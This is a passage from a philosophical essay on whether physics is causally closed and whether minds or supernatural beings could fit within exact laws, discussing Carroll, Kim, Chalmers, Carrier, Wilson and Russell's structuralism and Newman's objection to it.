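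Carroll does not consider it impossible to change the laws, but he wants to see the new equations. In quantum mechanics, the Born rule gives the probability of an outcome a as the squared size of its amplitude:

p(a) = |ψ_a|²

A dualist could replace it with p(a) = F(ψ_a, M_a), where M_a is some mental aspect of the situation and F is a new function. Chemical reactions might then run at slightly different rates in a brain than in a test tube, or an electron's mass and charge might depend on whether it was part of a conscious being. The dualist would have to specify what M_a is, how it changes and what happens to the conservation of energy. The simple proposal that every electron could be in a "happy" or a "sad" state, in addition to its known states, already conflicts with experiment, because electrons would then scatter off each other at rates measurably different from those observed.

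If the laws stay as they are, the mental aspects have no influence on anything people do, which Carroll says includes crying at a funeral, proposing marriage and arguing about consciousness. He considers this option even less promising, because he wants to explain a consciousness that affects what people do.

These two options match the main cases in the one-digit universe. Carroll also discusses the in-between case, in which a physical state P leads to a mental state M and M leads to behaviour B. If P settles M, he argues, one can shorten the chain to P leading to B, and for physical purposes M might as well not exist. He is right that we don't need M to predict B, but it is less clear that M does nothing, since one can shorten any chain of causes in this way. If one domino knocks over a second, which knocks over a third, we can predict the third's fall from the state of the first, but the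 second still knocked the third over.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Carroll's dilemma is a special case of an argument that the philosopher Jaegwon Kim began developing in the late 1980s. Kim's argument doesn't depend on any particular physics. Suppose Anna has a headache and reaches for an aspirin.

1. Her headache causes her hand to move.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, so something in her brain is enough to move her hand.
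3. An event does not have two separate sufficient causes, except in special cases such as a death by firing squad, where either of two bullets would have killed.
4. Anna's reaching is not such a case, and neither is ordinary behaviour in general.
5. So either the headache is the physical cause, or it does not move her hand after all.

The commentary *Kim on Causal Exclusion 2* gives Kim's 1996 version of premise 3: a single event can have no more than one sufficient cause unless it is a case of causal overdetermination. The argument needs a principle like this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* points out, premise 2 alone does not rule out souls. Anna's soul and her brain might both be sufficient causes of every movement she makes.

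Kim calls that idea absurd. If the two causes were independent, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that they always occur together. It would be less of a coincidence if a law of nature tied each headache to a brain event. E. J. Lowe defended a dualism of roughly this kind, in which systematic links between mind and body remove the coincidence. Premise 4 is therefore the weak point if the dualist can explain why the two causes always occur together.

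The argument also threatens a view held by many physicalists, that brain states determine mental states without being identical to them. Applied to geology, the same reasoning seems to imply that an earthquake causes nothing, because its atoms already account for all the effects. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the reasoning. One reply is that the two causes explain different things. When someone hails a taxi, the exact state of their brain explains the exact path of their arm, while their wish for a taxi explains why they made a hailing gesture at all, which could have followed many other paths.

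Causal closure allows for experiences that cause nothing because, as Barbara Montero notes in *Varieties of Causal Closure*, its usual versions do not restrict what physical events can cause. Anna's brain might cause a headache that has no effects. Epiphenomenalism is the view that all experiences are like this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives the example of a stubbed toe, where the injury excites nerve cells, which cause a pain, and the pain causes nothing, not even annoyance.

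### Why people talk about experience

The best-known objection to idle experience starts from the fact that people talk about their experiences. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgment. If physics is complete, every movement of Anna's lips when she says "My head hurts" has a physical explanation. If experience is non-physical, that explanation never has to mention how the headache feels. In a physical copy of our world without any experience, Anna would still say her head hurts, and people would still write the same books about the mystery of consciousness. Philosophers call the people in such a world zombies, and some use them in a separate argument against physicalism. Chalmers agrees that the result is strange but denies that it refutes his view.

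Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, used this point to argue against zombies in his essay *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008). If experience has no physical effects, he argues, it played no part in making Chalmers type papers about it. Something else in Chalmers's brain must have made him write that there is an inexplicable inner redness, and it would be an enormous coincidence that the sentence was true. Yudkowsky finds it far more plausible that whatever people mean by "consciousness" helps cause them to talk about it.

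Carroll, in *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, uses the same reasoning to challenge the evidence for non-physical experience. He compares a purely physical world with one based on consciousness in which matter behaves identically. People's claims to have inner experience have the same physical history in both worlds, so we cannot tell from the claims which world the speaker lives in. Carroll adds that introspection was the main reason to believe in non-physical experience in the first place.

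William James had raised a related objection in *Are We Automata?* (1879). Burns hurt and food is pleasant to a hungry person, as we would expect if feelings help keep animals alive. If feelings have no effects, natural selection cannot have favoured this arrangement, and a burn might just as well have felt pleasant while the hand jerked away.

Those who accept that experience is idle have answers. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), Jackson compared experience to the weight of a polar bear's coat. The weight doesn't help the bear, but it comes with the warmth, which does. He also noted that someone who reads in *The Times* that Spurs won can infer that *The Telegraph* reported it too, although neither report caused the other. Similarly, one brain process could cause both Anna's headache and her words, so the words would be a reliable sign of the headache.

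The polar bear example explains how a useless feature could evolve, but not why pain goes with injury and pleasure with food. The newspaper inference works because people have often seen both papers report the same matches. But nobody has compared experiences with brain processes without relying on someone's report or memory of the experience, and on this view the experience influenced neither the report nor the memory. Jackson later gave up the position, partly because he came to think that experiences must help cause what people say about them.

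Chalmers instead holds that Anna is directly acquainted with her headache, rather than knowing about it through its effects, and that the headache is itself part of her belief that she has one. Her zombie twin therefore lacks her evidence and does not have quite the same belief. This view is consistent, and it blocks Carroll's inference that Anna is no better placed than the zombie. Its drawback is that her evidence never influences what she says, writes or stores in her brain as a memory.

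The argument from talk gives a substantial reason to doubt that idle experience exists, though it does not prove that it doesn't. This makes the argument the most useful candidate for the missing premise in step 2. The premise concerns how people come to know and speak about their own minds, and physicists cannot establish it by completing their equations.

### Experience beneath the equations

The philosopher Philip Goff, a panpsychist, holds that consciousness is present throughout nature. He denies that we must either change the laws of physics or accept that experience has no effects. On his view, which derives from Bertrand Russell's, physicists describe how matter behaves but not what it is in itself. Goff thinks matter is in itself a form of consciousness. If so, experience does not compete with physical causes, because those causes are made of experience.

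Carroll answers with two identical coffee cups, one on a wooden table and one on an iron table. The iron does hold up its cup, but the fact that the table is iron doesn't help explain why the cup stays up, because any solid material would do. Goff replied in *A Surprise Point of Agreement With Sean Carroll* that this is enough for his view. A word processor can run on many different computers, but that doesn't mean the hardware of any one of them does nothing. If consciousness underlies behaviour as hardware underlies software, it has as much of a causal role as anyone could reasonably want.

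Goff seems right that experience could play a causal role in a world where the known equations hold exactly, so Carroll's dilemma, as it stands, leaves out a possibility. In the one-digit universe, this would be like finding out what the digit is made of. But Carroll also seems right that if a world made of something else would contain the same conversations, then our world being made of experience doesn't explain why people believe they have experiences.

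### Laws that might change inside brains

Other critics accept that the known laws may fail in complex systems. They defend strong emergence, the view that complex wholes have powers that nobody could derive, even in principle, from the laws governing their parts. Electrons in a living brain might then move in ways that no experiment on a few electrons would reveal.

Carroll argues that this contradicts the Core Theory. In that theory, a field at one point responds only to fields at the same point, so an electron follows the same rules in a rock and in a brain. Bacteria behave differently in a crowd because they have internal machinery that registers their surroundings, but electrons have no internal parts. A brain is also not an extreme environment. It contains about 10^27 particles, but if it were divided into cubes as wide as the electron's Compton wavelength, a standard length in particle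 physics, there would be fewer than one particle per 100,000 cubes.

The physicist Don Page drew a different lesson from Carroll's work, writing in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020) that there is "virtually no direct evidence" about whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. Carroll concedes that a force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that a brain would produce it and a cantaloupe would not, and that as far as he knows nobody has investigated this carefully. The case against such forces therefore depends mostly on extending principles that have succeeded everywhere else. Their success is a good reason to expect them to hold in brains, but it is weaker evidence than a direct measurement would be.

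A non-physical mind could not easily use quantum chances to act without breaking a physical law. Suppose that a nerve cell in Anna's brain fires or stays quiet depending on a quantum event with a probability of one half. If her wishes made it fire 60 per cent of the time, the Born rule would be false in her brain. If it instead fired half the time overall, but exactly when she wished, a simple count would show nothing unusual. But if her wish corresponded to some earlier state of her brain, the cell would always fire after that state, and the Born rule would again be false. The influence would be undetectable only if nothing physical beforehand were correlated with the wish, which is hard to reconcile with what neuroscientists know about decisions. Even then, causal closure would be false, because something non-physical would have settled whether the cell fired.

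### Whether energy conservation rules out an acting mind

Many philosophers think a much older argument settles the matter. If a non-physical mind moved the body, it would add energy to the brain, and energy is conserved. Leibniz raised an objection of this kind against Descartes in the 1690s, and Daniel Dennett has repeated it in modern times.

Pitts (2019), in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind*, argues that the objection begs the question. Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that energy is conserved if the laws are the same at all times, and the converse also holds. If a mind acted on a brain at certain moments, the physical laws governing the brain would be different at those moments, so we shouldn't expect its energy to be conserved then. Anyone who insists that it must be, without examining the brain, is assuming that no mind acts on it. Physicists routinely accept that outside influences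 can change a system's energy, as when someone pushes a child on a swing.

If minds moved matter, energy conservation could fail in a few cubic millimetres of brain and still hold elsewhere. Conservation is local, meaning that the energy in any region changes only by the amount that flows across its boundary. A failure in the brain would therefore not cause the collapse of physics, chemistry and even economics that the philosopher Mario Bunge feared.

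Pitts is just as critical of dualists who try to keep energy conserved. Lowe suggested that the soul might slightly alter the constants of nature. Cucu and Pitts, in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, reply that constants that vary over time break the symmetry on which conservation depends. In *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation*, Pitts argues that the same problem arises without souls if the deliciousness of pizza is non-physical and makes someone take a second helping, eating more than their body would have eaten anyway.

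Pitts thinks neuroscience and general relativity do count against a mind that acts on the physical world. Einstein's equations are more restrictive than older physics. In the simplest case, where the mind's influence is a single number at each point, that number must be the same at every place and time, so the influence could not move one person's hand at one moment. Pitts warns that the simplest case may not be representative. Butterfield also rejects the traditional objection in *Quantum Curiosities of Psychophysics*, but he points out that nobody has found unexplained gains or losses of energy in brains, although small ones would be hard to measure.

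### How likely new laws are

Adrian Kent, a quantum physicist at Cambridge, considers a world with our physics and no experience logically consistent. He also accepts James's objection to the view that experience has no effects, so he is drawn to the option that Carroll discourages, in which consciousness changes the laws of physics. In April 2026 he estimated a 0.2 probability that there are new laws, connected with consciousness, for how physical systems change over time (Kent 2026, *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*).

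He acknowledges that known physics describes living creatures very well and that any new effects must be very subtle, since no one has seen a dramatic anomaly. He also admits that he is still struggling even to sketch a theory in which experience has effects and its fit with survival makes sense. Unlike most participants in the dispute, he points to experiments that could bear on it, including searches for unexpected outputs from quantum computers and tests of quantum theory in which widely separated human observers look directly at the results.

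## The objection from belief in the supernatural

Most people believe in souls, spirits or gods, and some critics treat this as an objection to the four-step argument. They may have either of two points in mind, and some physicalists make a charge of their own in return:

- Believers reject step 1, so an argument that starts from step 1 cannot move them.
- Souls and gods might obey exact laws, so a fully mathematical universe could still contain them.
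- In return, some physicalists say that anyone who denies that minds are physical believes in the supernatural.

### How common the beliefs are

Between July 2023 and March 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 36,908 American adults about religion. Smith, Cooperman and colleagues (2025) report in *Religious and spiritual beliefs* that 86 per cent, including a third of atheists, believed people have a soul or spirit in addition to their physical body, and that 83 per cent believed in God or a universal spirit. When asked to choose between two statements, 79 per cent said that "something spiritual beyond the natural world" exists, even if it is invisible, and 19 per cent said that the natural world is all there is.

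*Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of more than 50,000 people in 36 countries. In Indonesia, 85 per cent thought there was definitely or probably life after death, compared with 70 per cent in the United States and 38 per cent in Sweden. Supernatural beliefs are also common outside organised religion. Only 7 per cent of Swedes said religion was very important in their lives, but nearly two-thirds believed that animals, parts of nature or objects can have spirits or spiritual energies.

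Philosophers are much less religious, but they disagree about minds. The organisers of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey invited 7,685 academic philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. Asked "Mind: physicalism or nonphysicalism?", about 52 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism, 32 per cent accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism, and 16 per cent gave some other answer. Only 19 per cent accepted or leaned towards theism. Because fewer than a quarter took part, the organisers reweighted the answers by gender and specialism to match the profession, which lowered support for physicalism by about two percentage points.

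None of these surveys asked whether mathematics can fully express the universe. In an earlier American survey, the Pew Research Center (2023) found that 74 per cent of adults thought there were some things science cannot possibly explain. But someone could agree because they think science can't explain why there is a universe at all, while accepting that everything in it obeys exact laws. Smith and colleagues report that 47 per cent of Americans said God or a higher power guided or allowed human evolution, but this answer is also ambiguous. God would break the known laws by changing the odds of particular mutations, but not by merely allowing evolution to happen. Many believers probably reject the claim that laws and a starting state fix every physical event or its chance, but the surveys don't measure how many.

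### Sound arguments that persuade nobody

Suppose Ben thinks he hears footsteps in the attic. His sister tells him that nobody is in the attic, because nobody is in the house. Her argument is valid, because the conclusion follows from the premise, and if the house is empty, it is also sound. But it is no use to Ben. The attic is part of the house, so the footsteps give him as much reason to doubt her premise as to doubt her conclusion.

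Ben's sister's argument may be sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. But it assumes something that Ben denies, which philosophers call begging the question. She could do better by showing him that the attic hatch is bolted from below and that the dust on the floor has no footprints. Ben can accept those observations without first agreeing that the house is empty.

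Step 1 could therefore be true, and the four-step argument sound, even though billions of people believe in souls. But the argument will not persuade those people unless its defenders can support step 1 with evidence they accept.

Whether the argument's defenders can answer this objection depends on how they read step 1. The every-fact reading leaves them in the same position as Ben's sister, because a believer in souls has no reason to grant it. They can offer evidence for the law reading, which concerns only physical events. A devout chemist and an atheist chemist can measure the same reaction and get the same result. Someone who thinks a soul moves the body has to say where the known equations fail in the brain, which is one side of Carroll's dilemma. That person can reject the premise, but then has to explain why the equations have worked so well everywhere else.

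Other believers can accept the law reading without giving up their belief in the supernatural. Every equation would still hold if a God chose the laws and never interfered with them, or if a soul had experiences but never moved anything, so the evidence for step 1 gives these believers no reason to change their minds.

The popularity of supernatural beliefs is only weak evidence against step 1, though the beliefs could still be true. Agreement is strong evidence when people reach it independently, as when ten witnesses who have never met describe the same car. But beliefs about the afterlife vary by country in a way that suggests people mostly learn them from one another. In the surveys that Evans and colleagues describe, 48 per cent of Indians believed in reincarnation, but only 43 per cent believed in life after death when asked about it in those words.

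### Gods and souls that obey laws

Pew Research Center's *God, spirits and the natural world* reports that 99 per cent of adults in the Philippines said they believed in God, and 59 per cent said that the natural world is all there is. At least 58 per cent must therefore have given both answers. Translation may explain some of this overlap, but many people who believe in God seem not to think of God as outside nature. We need a definition of "supernatural" to decide whether it applies to such a God.

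In a 2007 blog post, the historian Richard Carrier defined naturalism as the view that every mental thing is caused entirely by non-mental things and depends on them for its existence. He defined supernaturalism as the view that at least some mental things cannot be reduced to non-mental things.

American courts and scientific bodies have often treated "supernatural" as meaning "untestable", and Carrier thinks this is a mistake. The mechanism behind quantum events might be hidden from every possible observation, but nobody would call it supernatural for that reason. But if he became able to move objects by an act of will, everyone would call the power supernatural, and scientists could easily measure it.

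Carrier applies the definition to a god he calls Theostoa, loosely based on the theology of the ancient Stoics. Theostoa's body is pneuma, an invisible and indestructible material that fills the universe and touches everything, so he can sense and affect everything. The pneuma also stores his memories and produces his thoughts, as a brain would. Theostoa is natural if all of this results from interactions among particles of pneuma that have no minds of their own, but supernatural if any part of his mind is irreducibly mental. He adds that even a natural Theostoa would be compatible with naturalism only if his existence also had a wholly non-mental explanation.

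Souls could also be either natural or supernatural. Many people in antiquity thought of the soul as a fine material body that leaves the corpse at death. Carrier imagines that scientists learn to track these soul-bodies and measure their mass and elasticity. A soul-body would be natural if it thinks because it contains a second brain, perhaps one made of dark matter particles, and supernatural if it has no working parts and has a person's memories and feelings as basic properties. Both kinds of soul could survive death, and instruments could detect both.

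So far nothing in the definition concerns mathematics. Imagine a kitchen with a ghost whose only property is its anger, a whole number A. The ghost's anger on day n+1 depends on what happened on day n:

A(n+1) = A(n) + 1 if nobody greeted the ghost on day n

A(n+1) = 0 if somebody did

Every midnight the ghost throws a cup at a speed of 2A metres per second. If its anger starts at zero and nobody greets it for three days, the cup flies at 6 metres per second.

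Suppose this anger is basic, with no hidden mechanism producing it. The ghost is then supernatural in Carrier's sense. But its behaviour follows a law that anyone with a speed camera can test, and two lines of mathematics are enough to predict every throw. A universe that contained this kitchen could satisfy the law reading of step 1, provided that anger is allowed as a term in its laws.

The critics are therefore right that a fully mathematical universe could contain souls or gods. The ghost's anger has both of Butterfield's marks of a physical property, since it is a number that changes by law and an equation connects it to the speed of the cup. A defender of the argument who replied that step 1 is about the mathematics of physics would therefore find it hard to explain why anger is not a physical quantity.

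None of this is a reason to believe in ghosts. The known laws of physics contain no term for anger, and nobody has observed a cup moving in a way that requires one. But that is an empirical discovery about our universe, and it would be just as good a reason to disbelieve in ghosts if the laws were less exact.

### Whether evidence could favour a basic mind

In *Excluding the Supernatural* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky adopts Carrier's definition and calls it the best he has heard. He illustrates it with a dryad, a tree spirit who appears beside her tree and explains in English that she has to protect it. If a microscope revealed that she was made of parts like quarks and electrons, which follow physical laws and have no desires, people would soon think of her as ordinary.

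Yudkowsky is less sure than Carrier that evidence could ever favour the supernatural. He argues that if the usual scientific picture is right, a human brain is made of non-mental parts. Any prediction a person can derive from the idea of an irreducible God would then come from a reducible brain. So for every irreducible God there is a possible alien, built from ordinary parts, whose behaviour would match the same predictions. Yudkowsky concludes that people could never confirm that a mind was irreducible.

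He thinks scientists can still investigate religious claims by replacing the God with the matching alien and testing the predictions as usual. An archaeologist looking for the remains of Pharaoh's army at the Red Sea would do the same digging whether God or a technologically advanced alien was supposed to have parted the water.

We can check the claim about confirmation with some numbers. Suppose that before looking into the kitchen, an investigator considers three hypotheses:

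- There is no ghost (98.9 per cent).
- There is a ghost with hidden machinery that produces its anger (1 per cent).
- There is a ghost whose anger is basic (0.1 per cent).

For ten nights the cup flies at exactly the predicted speed. Suppose this result was certain under both ghost hypotheses and had a one-in-a-million chance without a ghost. By Bayes' theorem, the investigator should multiply each hypothesis's starting probability by the chance of the result under that hypothesis, then rescale the products to total 100 per cent. The probability of the ghost with machinery rises to about 91 per cent, and that of the basic ghost to about 9 per cent.

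Yudkowsky is right that the throws don't favour either ghost over the other. The odds remain ten to one in favour of machinery. But the basic ghost is now about ninety times more probable than it was, so the throws do confirm it in the ordinary sense.

The investigator can also look for the machinery. Suppose a search that would find existing machinery nine times out of ten finds nothing. The chance of that result is 10 per cent if there is machinery and 100 per cent if there is none, so the two hypotheses are now equally probable. Someone can still suppose that the machinery is too well hidden for that search to find, but this more specific hypothesis was less probable to begin with.

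Carrier makes a similar point with fiction. In the film *Forbidden Planet*, monsters appear when a man dreams of them, because a vast underground alien machine reads his mind and builds what he imagines. In the Harry Potter stories, a wizard says a word and light appears, with no machine involved. If people in the real world could cast such spells, and long investigation turned up no machine, Carrier thinks it would be unreasonable to keep insisting that one existed. He compares this to insisting that invisible faeries hold up aeroplanes, which nobody can strictly rule out either.

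Yudkowsky also suspects that the idea of an irreducible mind is confused, not just false, because people with reducible brains can only build models out of simple interacting things. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supernatural events that influence physical ones don't seem incoherent in themselves, since people can follow traditional stories in which immaterial beings intervene in the world. The parts of a model also need not correspond to parts of the thing modelled. A computer with billions of transistors can predict the path of an electron, which has no parts as far as anyone knows.

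Yudkowsky's suspicion is stronger for complicated minds. The kitchen ghost's mind is a single number, but a ghost that spoke English and remembered a thousand names would need a state that could vary in at least a thousand ways, and laws for how those variations affected one another. It would be hard to describe such a state without describing something like working parts. A believer would then have to explain why those parts were mental rather than parts of a strange machine.

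### Exact laws and basic minds

Whether something follows exact laws is a separate question from whether it has anything mental at its base. In *Naturalistic dualism*, Chalmers describes a further case in which both are true. He proposes psychophysical laws, basic principles that specify how experience depends on the physical features of the world.

| | Nothing mental at the base | Something mental at the base |
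|---|---|---|
| **Follows exact laws** | A brain, if physicalism is true; the natural god of pneuma | The kitchen ghost; experience under psychophysical laws |
| **Follows no exact laws** | An atom that swerves at moments no law governs, even as a matter of chance | A ghost that acts on whims no law governs, even as a matter of chance |

Calling something a ghost does not determine which column it belongs in. A ghost with a brain made of dark matter would move to the left-hand column, next to the god made of pneuma.

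The success of mathematical physics is evidence that the things physicists study belong in the top row. Everything in the right-hand column is supernatural in Carrier's sense. Exact laws do not rule out the top right-hand cell, so anyone who infers from them that nothing supernatural exists needs another reason to exclude that cell.

### Dualism without ghosts

Chalmers calls his position naturalistic because it treats experience as a lawful part of nature that scientists can study. His psychophysical laws would add to the laws of physics without changing them. One such law might be that whenever a brain is in state P, there is a pain of intensity f(P). Someone could accept that law and still deny that prayers change the weather or that anyone survives death.

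Chalmers compares this with electromagnetism in the nineteenth century. Physicists tried for decades to explain electrical and magnetic effects using the mechanics they already understood. Eventually they accepted electric charge as a basic feature of the world with its own laws. Charge does not reduce to mechanics, but nobody now thinks that makes it supernatural.

The blog post *Naturalism Defined* criticises Carrier for leaving no room for Chalmers's position. It also objects that naturalism is not only a view about minds, and proposes defining it as the view that science can describe all causes. Many philosophers use the word at least as broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Naturalism* lists Chalmers among those who understand naturalism in a generous sense.

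A drawback of the broader definition is that it counts the kitchen ghost as natural, because scientists could describe the cause of every throw. A wizard's spells would also be natural if they worked reliably. The author accepts that on this definition no scientific evidence could count against naturalism, since whatever scientists can describe is natural. Carrier's definition fits ordinary speech better here, because most people would say that a scientist who proved that spells work had discovered magic.

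Whether Carrier's definition counts Chalmers as a supernaturalist is also less clear than the complaint suggests, because Carrier gives two formulations of naturalism that may classify Chalmers differently. The first requires only that non-mental things cause every mental thing. Chalmers may satisfy it, since he thinks each experience occurs because of a physical state. The second requires that every mental thing reduce to non-mental things, which Chalmers denies because he holds that experience is basic. Carrier treats the two formulations as equivalent, and they nearly always give the same result for gods and ghosts.

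On the stricter formulation, anyone who denies physicalism about minds believes in the supernatural by definition. The charge is then true, but not much follows from it. Belief in ghosts has a poor reputation because investigators have looked into many reports and found draughts, hoaxes and mistakes. An investigator who traces a slamming door to a draught has learned nothing about whether a toothache is something over and above the state of a brain. Calling both beliefs supernatural makes it easy to mistake the evidence against ghosts for evidence against denying physicalism.

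The survey of philosophers also counts against treating the denial of physicalism as disguised religious belief. In the survey, 556 respondents accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism and 335 accepted or leaned towards theism, so at least 221 of the non-physicalists did not endorse theism. Theism and non-physicalism do tend to go together, since the correlation between theism and physicalism was −0.52. But many philosophers reject physicalism because they think it leaves out experience, and their arguments for this don't involve God.

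The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made a better objection in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), which is that psychophysical laws would be unlike the basic laws physicists know. Those laws relate simple things, such as the charges of two particles and the distance between them, and a law that attached a pain to a certain arrangement of billions of neurons would not. Chalmers can answer that the most basic psychophysical laws might relate experience to something much simpler than a whole brain, but nobody has yet written down such a law. This seems a fair reason to find naturalistic dualism less plausible, and it doesn't depend on comparing the view to a belief in ghosts.

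### What counts as physical

Everyone in this dispute needs to know what "physical" means, but defining it faces a well-known problem. The problem is called Hempel's dilemma, after Carl Hempel, who raised it in 1969.

One option is to define the physical as whatever appears in today's physics, which is incomplete. Physicists don't know what dark matter is, for example. If it turns out to be a new kind of particle, this definition makes it non-physical, and physicalism is false for a reason that has nothing to do with minds.

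The other option is to define the physical as whatever will appear in the final, correct physics. Nobody knows what that physics will contain, and it might even include minds, so it is hard to know what a physicalist is claiming. If physicists in the haunted kitchen added A to their equations, the ghost's anger would become a physical quantity, and physicalism could be true in a universe with a ghost.

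Some physicalists accept the first option. Andrew Melnyk argued in 1997 that physicalists can treat their view as scientists treat their best current theories, which scientists prefer to the available rivals even though they expect to revise them. The first option is also less damaging to physicalism about minds than it looks, because Carroll's Core Theory covers the particles and forces that affect a brain, though it leaves out dark matter. A physicalist could therefore claim that the things in the Core Theory fix everything about minds, and postpone claims about the rest of the universe. This claim has a definite meaning, but physicalists still have to defend it against dualists who accept the same physics.

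Jessica Wilson proposed a different repair in *On Characterizing the Physical* (2006). On her account, a basic entity is physical if it meets two conditions:

1. Current or future physics treats it approximately accurately.
2. It is not fundamentally mental, meaning that it does not by itself have a mind or give one to anything else.

The first condition allows for dark matter and whatever else physicists may discover. The second excludes experience as Chalmers conceives it, and also the ghost's anger, even if physicists have to include that anger in their equations. A brain can still think and feel even if none of its electrons does, because this condition applies only to what is basic.

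The second condition excludes the supernatural from a physicalist's universe, even if the laws are not exact. Exact laws alone would not exclude the kitchen ghost. If a universe consisted of atoms that sometimes swerved at moments no law governed, and nothing basic in it were mental, it would contain nothing supernatural in Carrier's sense, though mathematicians could not write down laws for it.

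The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another way to repair the definition besides Wilson's condition. On this approach, by Barbara Montero and David Papineau (2005), a physicalist about the mind holds that whatever makes up mental things can also be found in stones, rivers and other things that are not special. The two tests give the same result for the kitchen ghost, provided that stones do not feel anger. They may differ on panpsychism. If every stone contains a small amount of experience, a panpsychist might pass the Montero and Papineau test while clearly failing Wilson's.

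The tests also differ over basic forces that are not mental. Some biologists once believed that living things alone had a life force, which could not be reduced to chemistry. If it had existed and physicists had come to describe it, it would have met both of Wilson's conditions, because a life force need not think or feel. It would have failed the other test, because stones do not have it. Anyone who thinks a life force would be supernatural therefore needs a wider definition than Carrier's or Wilson's.

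A defender of the four-step argument can add to step 1 the premise that nothing basic is mental. It follows that there are no ghosts whose anger is basic, and no experiences of the kind Chalmers believes in. But dualists deny this premise, so the defender has to support it independently. Carrier offers the record of past investigation as support. He thinks supernatural claims have failed so consistently that scientists can sensibly try natural explanations first, although they should change their minds if the evidence ever turned out differently.

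That record is strong evidence against minds that move objects, answer prayers or leave the body, because investigators could have detected those effects and didn't. It is much weaker evidence against a basic experience that no instrument could detect.

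## Whether a mathematical description leaves out experience

Many philosophers who doubt that minds are physical accept every equation in physics, but think nobody could learn from even a complete and correct physics what a toothache feels like. The economist Bryan Caplan made this complaint in a 2009 post on Econlib, writing that no physics textbook contains even an attempt to get from neurons firing to the fact that he feels pain, and that nobody can see a pain through a microscope. One reader replied that nobody finds anything that means "apple" among an apple's atoms either, and that this doesn't make apples non-physical.

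The reader has a point, because someone who knew the position of every atom could work out that they formed something round, juicy and about as big as a fist. Caplan therefore needs the stronger claim that nobody could work out the pain from the physics, however long they tried.

### The structure argument

Philosophers have an argument for that stronger claim:

1. Physicists describe only structure and change: how things are related, and how those relations develop over time.
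2. From truths about structure and change, one can deduce only more truths about structure and change.
3. Truths about what an experience is like are not truths about structure and change.
4. So nobody can deduce what an experience is like from physics.

Premise 1 is plausible because of how physicists describe an electron's properties. Its mass is how strongly it resists a push and how strongly gravity acts on it. Its charge is how it and other charged things push each other. In a 1996 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism*, David Chalmers calls the resulting picture "a giant causal flux" and adds that we can't learn from it what the causation relates.

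Chess offers an analogy for premise 2. A reader can work out from the written moves of a game who won and how many pawns survived, but not whether the pieces were wood or ivory. A toothache illustrates premise 3. A dentist could record that it throbs twice a second, is on the left side and gets worse with cold drinks. The record describes structure and change, but it seems to leave out the fact that the tooth hurts.

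"Structure" is hard to define in a way that suits all three premises. If it means relations to other things, premise 1 is false, because physicists describe round things and a ball is round whatever else exists. Derk Pereboom instead counts a property as structural if it results from relations among a thing's parts, as roundness results from the distances between bits of the ball. But then a physicalist can ask why pain couldn't likewise be a feature of the whole brain that results from relations among its parts. Daniel Stoljar divides the argument into several versions and concludes that none of them succeeds. The argument's defenders can answer, relying mainly on premise 3, that everyone understands how distances add up to roundness but nobody has any idea how they could add up to pain.

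Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that physicalism is false. Many physicalists think the physical facts fix a person's experiences even though nobody can deduce the experiences from those facts, and they might be right.

### From Russell to Chalmers

The modern argument starts with Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), though Leibniz made a similar complaint against Descartes in 1702. Russell asked what people can infer about the physical world from their perceptions. He reasoned that if someone hears two notes at once, two physically different stimuli must have reached the ear. Notes also run from low to high, so some property of the stimuli must form a matching series. But the listener cannot infer that this property resembles the sound of a high or low note. Russell concluded that people can know the structure of the physical world but not its intrinsic character.

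A year later the astronomer Arthur Eddington wrote that physicists know atoms only through "pointer readings" on their instruments. He thought his own brain was the one exception, because he also knew from the inside that consciousness lay behind the readings. Grover Maxwell and Michael Lockwood revived these ideas in the 1970s and 1980s, and Chalmers brought them to a wide audience in the 1990s.

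### Newman's objection

In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman argued that someone who knew only the structure of the physical world would know almost nothing about it. He defined two systems as having the same structure if their members can be paired off so that whenever two members of one system are related, their partners in the other are related too, and vice versa. For example, if a drawing has a dot for each person at a party and a line between the dots of every two people who know each other, it has the same structure as the party.

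Suppose a physicist says that the hidden part of the world consists of three objects ordered by some relation R. R holds from the first to the second, from the second to the third, and from the first to the third, and in no other case. "Older than" has this pattern among three sisters of different ages.

Now take any three objects, such as a teaspoon, the Moon and the Eiffel Tower. Logicians usually treat a relation as nothing more than a set of pairs, so we can write one down:

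R = {(teaspoon, Moon), (Moon, Eiffel Tower), (teaspoon, Eiffel Tower)}

This relation has the pattern the physicist described. We could do the same with any other three objects, so the physicist can be wrong only if there aren't exactly three hidden objects.

A rival who claimed a different pattern would also be right. Three objects form nine ordered pairs, counting each object's pairing with itself. A relation can include or omit each pair, so there are 2^9 = 512 possible relations. If we ignore which object is which, these relations fall into 104 patterns, and any three objects have relations that fit every one of them. Physicists who each claimed a different one of these patterns would therefore not be disagreeing.

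Newman considered the objection that a list of pairs is not a real relation, and replied with an example. Suppose that physicists already know one structure of four events and use it to label them a, α, β and γ. The relation "labelled with a letter from a different alphabet" is more than a list. It links a to each of the other three events and links none of those three to each other, so the events also have this new structure. To exclude such cases, Russell would have to say that the relation physicists have discovered is important and that this one is trivial. But Newman argued that someone who knows only which things two relations hold between cannot judge which relation is more important.

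Russell conceded Newman's point in a letter of April 1928. He said he had always assumed that people know more than structure, namely that physical events are continuous in space and time with their own perceptions. In *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (2017), Landini argues that a "not" is missing from the published letter, and that restoring it changes how Russell seems to have understood the challenge.

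### The general form, and replies

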